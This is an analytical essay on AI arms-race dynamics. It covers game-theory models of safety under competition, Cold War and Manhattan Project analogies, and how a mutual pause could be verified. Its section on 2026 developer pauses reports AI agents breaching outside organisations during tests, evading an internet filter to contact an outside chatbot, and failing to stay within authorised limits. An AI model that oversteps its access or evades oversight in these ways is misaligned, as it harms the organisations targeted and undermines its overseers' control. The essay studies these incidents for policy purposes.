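Ferguson describes two AI races, one among about five companies and another between the two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger claim, that the race to AGI is really between mostly American companies. A company that is months behind its competitors may lose customers, staff and investors very soon, whereas a Chinese breakthrough is a more distant worry.

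The distinction affects what could slow development. If American companies are mainly racing one another, Congress could slow them all down by law without China's consent. But if they are mainly racing China, such a law would slow them but not their main competitor.

But the two races are hard to separate. In Richardson's equations, competition among American companies is part of g because it has nothing to do with China. This competition still raises the American level, x, and China reacts to x whatever caused it. A purely commercial boom in California could therefore start an arms race even if no one in Washington intended one.

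Companies also cite China in domestic policy debates. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has argued that rules on using copyrighted material would harm American prospects in a race with China. Leading the Future, a political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warns that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". Ferguson reports that the group raised more than $125 million in a year. Rendall and colleagues compare these warnings to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A company's financial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for its warning, though it doesn't make the warning false.

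### How talk of a race can create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It could make governments feel insecure, discourage them from talking to each other and eventually cause a real race.

Suppose an American leader says the country must win the AI race. Opponents of safety rules cite the statement, and development speeds up. Chinese officials notice both, so they spend more and share less. Without anyone having lied, American officials can then point to the spending and secrecy as proof that they were right.

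Parts of this sequence are already visible. In a congressional hearing quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a House Republican said "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". The paper argues that such language has made lawmakers more willing to give up regulation. According to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S.*, a Chinese embassy spokesman responded to the 2025 threat assessment by saying that Washington had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony. This is a standard diplomatic complaint and does not show that American rhetoric changed any Chinese plans.

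The evidence is clearer that the American public would react to a foreign programme. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 and found that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, while 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support roughly doubled, to 25%.

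A leader who convinces voters that a rival is building such weapons could therefore win majority support for a minority position, even if the claim is false. However, the poll asked about a hypothetical case involving weapons, not superintelligence. Most Americans are more cautious about superintelligence. In Future of Life Institute polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It would be useful to know how many would still say so if they thought China was about to build it.

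### The missile gap

The "missile gap", the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, suggests that correcting a mistake may not undo its effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

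The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. By September 1961, intelligence analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. Kennedy nevertheless sped up missile production that spring, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

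The false race may also have helped cause a real one. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. It might have built them anyway, since it already had a serious missile programme. But American planners had prepared for the largest force the Soviet Union might build, and Soviet planners then had to deal with the resulting American force.

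States could make a similar mistake about AI more easily, because satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has but not how good its models are. Companies on both sides also have reasons to boast, as Khrushchev did.

### The German bomb that did not exist

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German atomic bomb. The German army had given up direct control of its nuclear research in 1942, after concluding that the research would not produce a weapon in time for the war. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

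The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany abandoned its effort to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, and he is usually described as the only scientist who left on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the bomb that July.

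In Richardson's terms, Germany's level had turned out to be close to zero, but the Manhattan Project kept going because of g. The United States was still at war with Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and General Groves wanted to finish. The project was no longer part of a race with Germany by the test of whether one side would do less if the other did less.

If inspectors proved that a rival such as China had no superintelligence project, the news might have just as little effect, because American companies would still want to beat one another and officials might still want the technology. But the Alsos papers arrived only eight months before the bomb's first test. Similar evidence in 1942, before the government had built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, would have given opponents of the bomb project a much stronger case.

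## How competition weakens safety

A developer that makes its AI safer usually gives up some speed, because the same researchers and chips could have made the system more capable. Without competitors, the developer would only finish later, but in a race the delay can make it lose. If a careless developer causes a disaster, everyone else shares the harm. Companies and governments may therefore take risks in competition that none of them would take alone.

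Researchers have used game theory to study when competition weakens safety most. Their models give conflicting results on whether a developer with a bigger lead takes more care. This matters because the usual argument that a developer can race safely depends on it having a lead.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the first AI determines the outcome for everyone.

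A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, that seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.1, it nearly always does.

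Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

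In each case, s stops at 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

The first formula comes from setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to the loss. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

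The third formula depends on what the second team would do. To overtake the leader, it would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s, so its AI would succeed with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader set its safety any higher, the second team would cut its own precautions and win.

Ferguson's two AI races, between two superpowers and among about five companies, suggest which cases to try. With µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

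| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won. With more teams, the leader also tends to have a closer rival. The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so when µ = 2 it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Enmity between teams raises the danger too, because it makes losing worse.

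Surprisingly, a team may take more risks when it knows its position in the race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to hurry. Without this information, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

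In all of these cases the teams run extra risk, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

Nobody can measure µ or e for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team also has a fixed capability and makes a single decision, and even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Later models change these assumptions.

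### If luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how "decisive" the race is. When m is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one in the original model.

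Suppose two states are equally capable, know it, and think losing is as bad as a disaster. The model's payoffs then imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. If m is 2, a state that cut its safety by 0.5 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which isn't enough to tempt either state, so both take full precautions. If m is 4, the same cut would raise the chance to 88%, so each state takes only half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. If m is 10, the cut would make victory almost certain, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

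Luck also changes the effect of information. In one of the paper's simulations, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge mainly shows weak states that they have little hope of winning, so they stop taking risks to win. Exaggerated claims that superintelligence is certain and close could therefore do harm by making governments think a little extra speed will decide the race.

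In this model, a bigger lead still makes the race safer when both sides know about the lead. But the danger rises if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example in a failed test. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Assuming that the loser can cause a disaster is probably more realistic for AI, since the trailing state's system could escape its developers' control before the leader finishes.

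Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two historical examples. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States rushed to catch up. Its first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957, and it put one into orbit the next month. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Both examples fit the theory, but they are easy to explain in other ways. Few of South Africa's neighbours could have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the weapons.

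### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, challenges the idea that a large lead is safe. In its model, states learn over time how to build the same capability more safely, and each can wait or deploy what it already has. A laggard can fall so far behind that it has almost no hope of winning if it waits, while its existing technology is still good enough to be worth the risk of deploying.

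As a simplified example, suppose a country values its own victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. If it is behind and waits, it has a 5% chance of winning and a 95% chance that its rival wins safely, so waiting is worth 0.43. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance that its rival wins safely. Deploying is worth 0.50, so the country deploys despite the risk of disaster.

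If the same country catches up, waiting gives it an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.70. Deploying early might now give it a 60% chance of winning, with the same 20% chance of disaster, but that is worth only 0.68, so it waits. Early deployment also requires enmity. If the country valued its rival's victory at 0.8, it would wait even when it was behind.

A large lead is safest when the laggard is too weak to gamble or doesn't much mind losing. If the laggard is capable and hostile, a larger lead can make a disaster more likely. The leader may also become less careful because it wants to finish before the laggard causes an accident.

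*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the point about laggards. It found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. The game's payoffs encouraged risk. Against a rival who always played safe, unsafe play earned about 122 points if there was no disaster, compared with 59 for safe play, so playing safe was the better reply only if the chance of disaster was above 51.5%. A game played for points is weak evidence of how a government would behave, although presidents may also dislike falling behind.

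*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can backfire. If a powerful system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, both states may refuse to use it. If researchers cut the chance to 15%, both may deploy it, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements eventually make everyone safer. This is a reason to be careful about modest safety gains, but a weak reason to stop the research, since hostile states might have deployed the system anyway.

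### If the race has many rounds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, leave out differences in capability altogether. Two identical countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost, c, if either accelerates. A careful country facing an accelerating rival has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. Both countries accelerate whatever the other does if

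(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A − B is 10 and x is 0.2, the left side is 3. Mutual caution is then stable if the shared cost is more than 3 and each country trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues also found that the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Because the countries are identical, the report cannot show whether a larger lead would make either of them safer.

Its more original result concerns time. In another version the countries choose once and then develop AI for many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p. Meanwhile each country earns C per round if both are careful, or F if it accelerates alone. Mutual caution now holds if

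((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and c set at 2, a one-off race would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is worthwhile when its payoff per round is only 0.11 higher than that of acceleration. At 50%, the payoff has to be 1 higher, nine times as much. Caution could therefore be quite easy to sustain while AGI seems distant and become much harder as it approaches. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed during the race, so they do not model that change directly.

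*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. The firms have more reason to slow down when the hazard is higher, when safety research progresses faster and when they are more patient. But under one common assumption about the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can. Faster safety research may therefore not end a race if each firm expects the other to keep going.

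### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. They start from two premises that supporters of a race already accept and draw out the consequences:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, and might attack it or steal from it.
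4. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe, and a race makes it more likely.
5. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people commanding it could overpower their own country's institutions.
6. Governments should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should hold back if they trust their rivals to do the same.

Under the third premise, a country can race without a serious risk of war in three cases. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, in which case it doesn't need to race them. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the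 project.

The fourth premise is the strongest. If AI improved slowly, other countries would have time to copy it, sabotage it or catch up, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is most plausible if AI improves suddenly, but developers would then have the least time to learn how to control it. Supporters of racing can't easily claim the advantage of a sudden leap without also accepting its danger.

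The fifth premise applies more to some governments than others. An American president might fear that superintelligence would destroy democracy by concentrating power, but a dictator might see that concentration as a benefit. It would give him a reason to hold back only if he thought someone else would end up in command.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that governments care most about survival. A government that also wants supremacy may accept some danger to get it. Even a government concerned only with survival may race if it doesn't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence.

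They reply that trust need not be perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But they make being left behind only slightly worse than racing together. If being left behind scored −20, the state would need to think its rival was more than 72% likely to hold back. The trap is therefore a good argument against racing for its own sake, but a weaker argument for holding back when a government thinks it is the only one willing to stop.

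### Who would spend a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of an intelligence explosion is a reason to get further ahead. A country could then use part of its lead for safety, he says, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion or moving much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could easily decide whether things go well. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also want to get it first.

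The original model partly supports him. When e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so it uses the whole lead for precautions. A lead of 0.25 leaves a 75% risk of disaster, and a lead of 1 leaves none.

But that leader gains nothing from finishing early except victory, and it knows exactly how far behind its rival is. A real government would know much less. If China is 6 to 12 months behind, a six-month delay would leave a lead of six months at best and none at worst. If Chinese spies stole the newest model during the delay, the two countries could end up level even in the best case.

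The top American developers also share the lead over China. If they are as close to each other as Amodei thinks, the first to stop for six months would probably fall behind another American company long before China caught up. A willing government could make them all stop, or merge them into a central project.

Leaders may not want to slow down, because they often see a lead as a success to protect. President Trump, for instance, cited the American lead over China as a reason to postpone his order on testing new AI models. The Manhattan Project also did not slow down after it learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

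A lead makes caution possible, but leaders also need a reason to slow down. They are most likely to do so if they have seen the danger for themselves, know what they would do with the extra time, and expect the delay to be short.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

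This is very close to what the original model predicts. The company openly made its caution depend on Δ. The change is especially notable because Anthropic talks more about safety than most of its competitors. Anthropic might still pause if it had a large lead, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but large leads are rare when the top companies are months apart.

The Pentagon's January strategy also put speed before caution, and Hegseth did not make this depend on whether the United States was ahead. In the models, developers rush because rivals force them to, but officials may simply prefer speed.

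Developers had a reason to slow down in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of the training for its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

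Anthropic had a similar problem. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

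OpenAI went further in September. After one of its agents got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

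These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the theory. The companies knew they were close competitors, yet each stopped valuable work without waiting for the others. They may have thought that a few weeks would not decide the race, which would mean that m is still fairly low in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Or the incidents may have convinced them that the danger was greater than they had believed.

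A company may also be careful out of self-interest. If its agents break into other organisations, it faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so much of the harm falls on the company itself. The models are about a danger that everyone shares, and a company might be less careful when most of the harm would fall on other people.

The summer pauses were also short, since two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run. Astra was the first model the company had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, though it restricted the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is a somewhat stronger sign of restraint, because it would use up about half of a three-month lead.

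The pauses show that developers will stop briefly after a visible accident. They provide much less evidence about whether developers would stop for a danger nobody has seen yet, or whether a government would stop if it believed it was weeks from a decisive advantage.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project faced a possible danger of that kind. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of physicists to Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans to fuse. If the reaction spread, it would destroy all complex life on Earth.

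Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that it would not happen. Robert Serber, who was also there, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that the question was open for only a few hours. Oppenheimer nevertheless discussed the possibility with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's plutonium research. According to Serber, it then got into a document sent to Washington, and officials kept asking about it.

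Compton gave a more dramatic account in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, which Katzke and Futerman quote. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. Buck reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *Ultimate Catastrophe?* (1976), Bethe insisted that there had never been any such chance.

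Accounts also differ on how long the worry lasted. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller urged the government to delay so that physicists could do more work, and that he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. Serber's account is hard to reconcile with that. General Groves recalled in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that Enrico Fermi annoyed him just before the test by offering bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Fermi was probably joking, but the question had clearly not been forgotten.

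The most complete known calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, a year after the test. They found that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

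Scientists inside the project therefore raised the danger, checked it and judged the risk small enough. Compton and Oppenheimer carried on with the work, and Groves and Oppenheimer went ahead with the test. There seems to be no public record of an elected leader deciding how small the risk had to be, and people in other countries, who would have died if the scientists had been wrong, had no say.

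The case is somewhat encouraging, because fear of a German bomb did not stop the physicists from checking. But the check took a few people a short time and did not hold up the project. Nobody had to choose between a six-month delay and a serious chance of catastrophe, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Groves would have accepted such a delay.

Good physicists can also get such calculations wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo produced about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Toby Ord uses this mistake in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue that the ignition calculation deserved less trust than it received.

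AI developers have a harder problem, because no known equation predicts whether a system will stay under control after it has improved itself. If they estimated the chance of losing control at 10%, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, that would be more than 30,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. To lower it, they would need to experiment on the systems themselves, which would take far longer than Bethe's calculation did.

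## Stopping development by mutual agreement

A developer that stops alone can fall behind those that continue. OpenAI cited this disadvantage of its own September pause when it called for common standards on 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. If two governments stopped together, neither would fall behind the other, but each would need to be confident that the other had really stopped.

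### What an agreement could limit

A pause would stop developers from training more capable models for a set period. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in early October 2026. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models efficiently and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models. This would remove most of the means for an intelligence explosion, because a model could no longer train its successor. But data centres are already full of chips that can train models, and somebody would have to monitor them. Existing AI could also look for better algorithms during the pause, though it could test few of them, and development might then restart from a much stronger position.

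A cap would let development continue up to a ceiling. Governments could cap computing power, measured as the number of calculations in a training run, or capability, meaning what the finished model can do. OpenAI proposed a capability cap for the whole industry that could change as safeguards improved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers base such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

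Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity also measures only part of a model's ability. After basic training, developers now reward models for solving problems, which can make a model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests.

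A ban on automated AI research would address an intelligence explosion most directly. On 30 November, Amodei suggested a milder version for US law, a compulsory wait before a new model may build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, whereas Fraza reported 14 days.

The difference is important. In the earlier example of an explosion, each generation of AI makes research 50% faster, and the tenth arrives after about 35 months. A 90-day wait after each of the first nine generations would add about 27 months, but a 14-day wait would add only about four. The wait also matters more as research speeds up. The tenth generation takes less than ten days to build, so with a 90-day wait there could never be more than about four generations a year. (This assumes that work on the successor stops during the wait. If the older model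 could carry on with it, the delay would be shorter.)

Rules on the military use of AI, such as a rule that a person must approve an attack, would hardly affect an intelligence explosion, because a country could obey every such rule and still hand all of its AI research to AI. They might, however, make an AI error less likely to start a war.

### What would make a pact hold

No court could force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI. A pact would last only if both governments wanted to keep it, which probably requires four things:

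1. Both fear the result of racing more than they want to win.
2. Each can check whether the other is obeying the limit.
3. Each has time to respond if the other cheats.
4. A government that obeys stays reasonably safe even if the other cheats.

Fear will help two governments agree to stop developing AI only if the danger they fear is a shared one. If both mainly fear losing control of AI, they may be in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to stop as long as it expects the other to stop too. But stopping looks dangerous to a government that mainly fears losing the race.

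The time needed to cheat can matter as much as the quality of inspections. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that needs two years has only an 8% chance of staying hidden to the end, but one that needs three months has a 73% chance. The other country also needs time to respond. If it would take six months to restart its own programme, it must find the two-year project within 18 months, and it has a 15% chance of failing to do so. It could not respond in time to the three-month project even if it found it on the first day. Governments would therefore find a pact easier to keep if they agreed on it well before AI could do most AI research.

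The fourth condition creates a dilemma. A country that kept its chips and research teams could quickly catch up with a cheater, so complying with the pact would be safer. But a cheater could use the same kind of chips and teams to break the pact quickly. Destroying the chips would slow everyone down, including the countries that would need to catch up with a cheater.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so sales records would show where most of them went. But *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, published by The Straits Times, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. A count of chips legally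 sold to China could therefore miss close to 40% of its computing power. The United States tightened its rules on chips and rented computing in November, which may lower those shares. China is also building its own chip industry, and outsiders could count that output only if Beijing opened its factories' records.

Instruments inside data centres could measure the traffic between chips, which satellites cannot see. This would show more about how companies use their chips, because large training runs make thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a model can answer a user's question on a handful. Yonadav Shavit suggested another method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly save snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare a sample of the snapshots with the developer's account of the training. If a hidden training run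 uses 1% of a company's chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

Neither method would find chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. Both would also be much better at verifying a pause than a ban on automated research, because an AI agent that writes code for a bank uses its chip in much the same way as one that writes code for the next model.

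Inspectors would probably have to read the agents' instructions and question the staff to tell those two apart. Such inspections come closest to checking what a company is trying to do, but the company could give sensitive work an innocent name or move it elsewhere before a visit.

Intelligence agencies can look for sites that a government does not declare. A defector or an intercepted message might reveal a secret project that every official check had missed. But agencies cannot count on getting such evidence, and their government may be unable to show it without exposing the source. The accused country would deny the project, and allies would have to decide whom to believe.

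Better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A fixed cap would then allow more capable models each year. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but the projects they had to detect would become smaller and easier to hide.

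A strict cap on computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers use large numbers of chips to test new algorithms, but it is unclear by how much. If AI on existing chips could find improvements much faster than people do, the cap could become useless within months, so it would need to be combined with a limit on automated research.

### When inspection reveals too much

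Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Equipment for making nuclear weapons is fairly easy to recognise, but armies and companies often use identical AI. To tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, inspectors would need so much access that they would also learn military and commercial secrets.

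To check that an American laboratory was obeying a ban on automated research, Chinese inspectors would have to see what its AI agents were working on, which could include its newest methods. If the American lead consists largely of such methods, a thorough inspection could give much of it away. President Trump seems to have had this in mind in September, when he rejected closer cooperation with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

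The weaker country has its own reason to keep inspectors out, since they might be looking for targets to attack. In 1999 US officials admitted that American spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to recognise instead of trying to control all AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have a commercial reason to join because governments could pay more for systems that met the standards and exclude those that didn't. The standards could make rules on military use easier to check, but they wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion from starting in a civilian laboratory.

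The same idea may be more useful when applied to training. If all the chips in a data centre were inference-only, an inspector could examine them without seeing the model. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar solution, called an information barrier, which measures a warhead but shows the inspector only whether it passed. Nobody has shown that either method would satisfy two governments that distrust each other about AI, but both could shrink the dead zone.

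### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced many of these problems in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge a government's intentions.

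Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

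The American service chiefs had urged Baruch to keep the bombs until a control system had proved itself. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, told him that the bomb deterred aggression and that the United States could not yet limit its ability to make or use the bomb.

Each side wanted the other to take the risk during the changeover. If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, it would have opened its territory to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. A freeze on AI could look similar to China, because the leading country would keep the better models. But Stalin was already building his own bomb, so perhaps no order of steps would have satisfied him.

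### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The best chance for restraint may have come three years later. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

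Their suggestion came close to meeting two of the conditions for a pact. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, so nobody would need inspectors. They also thought the American stock of atomic bombs was large enough to retaliate against a country that built or used a hydrogen bomb, so the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union broke the pledge.

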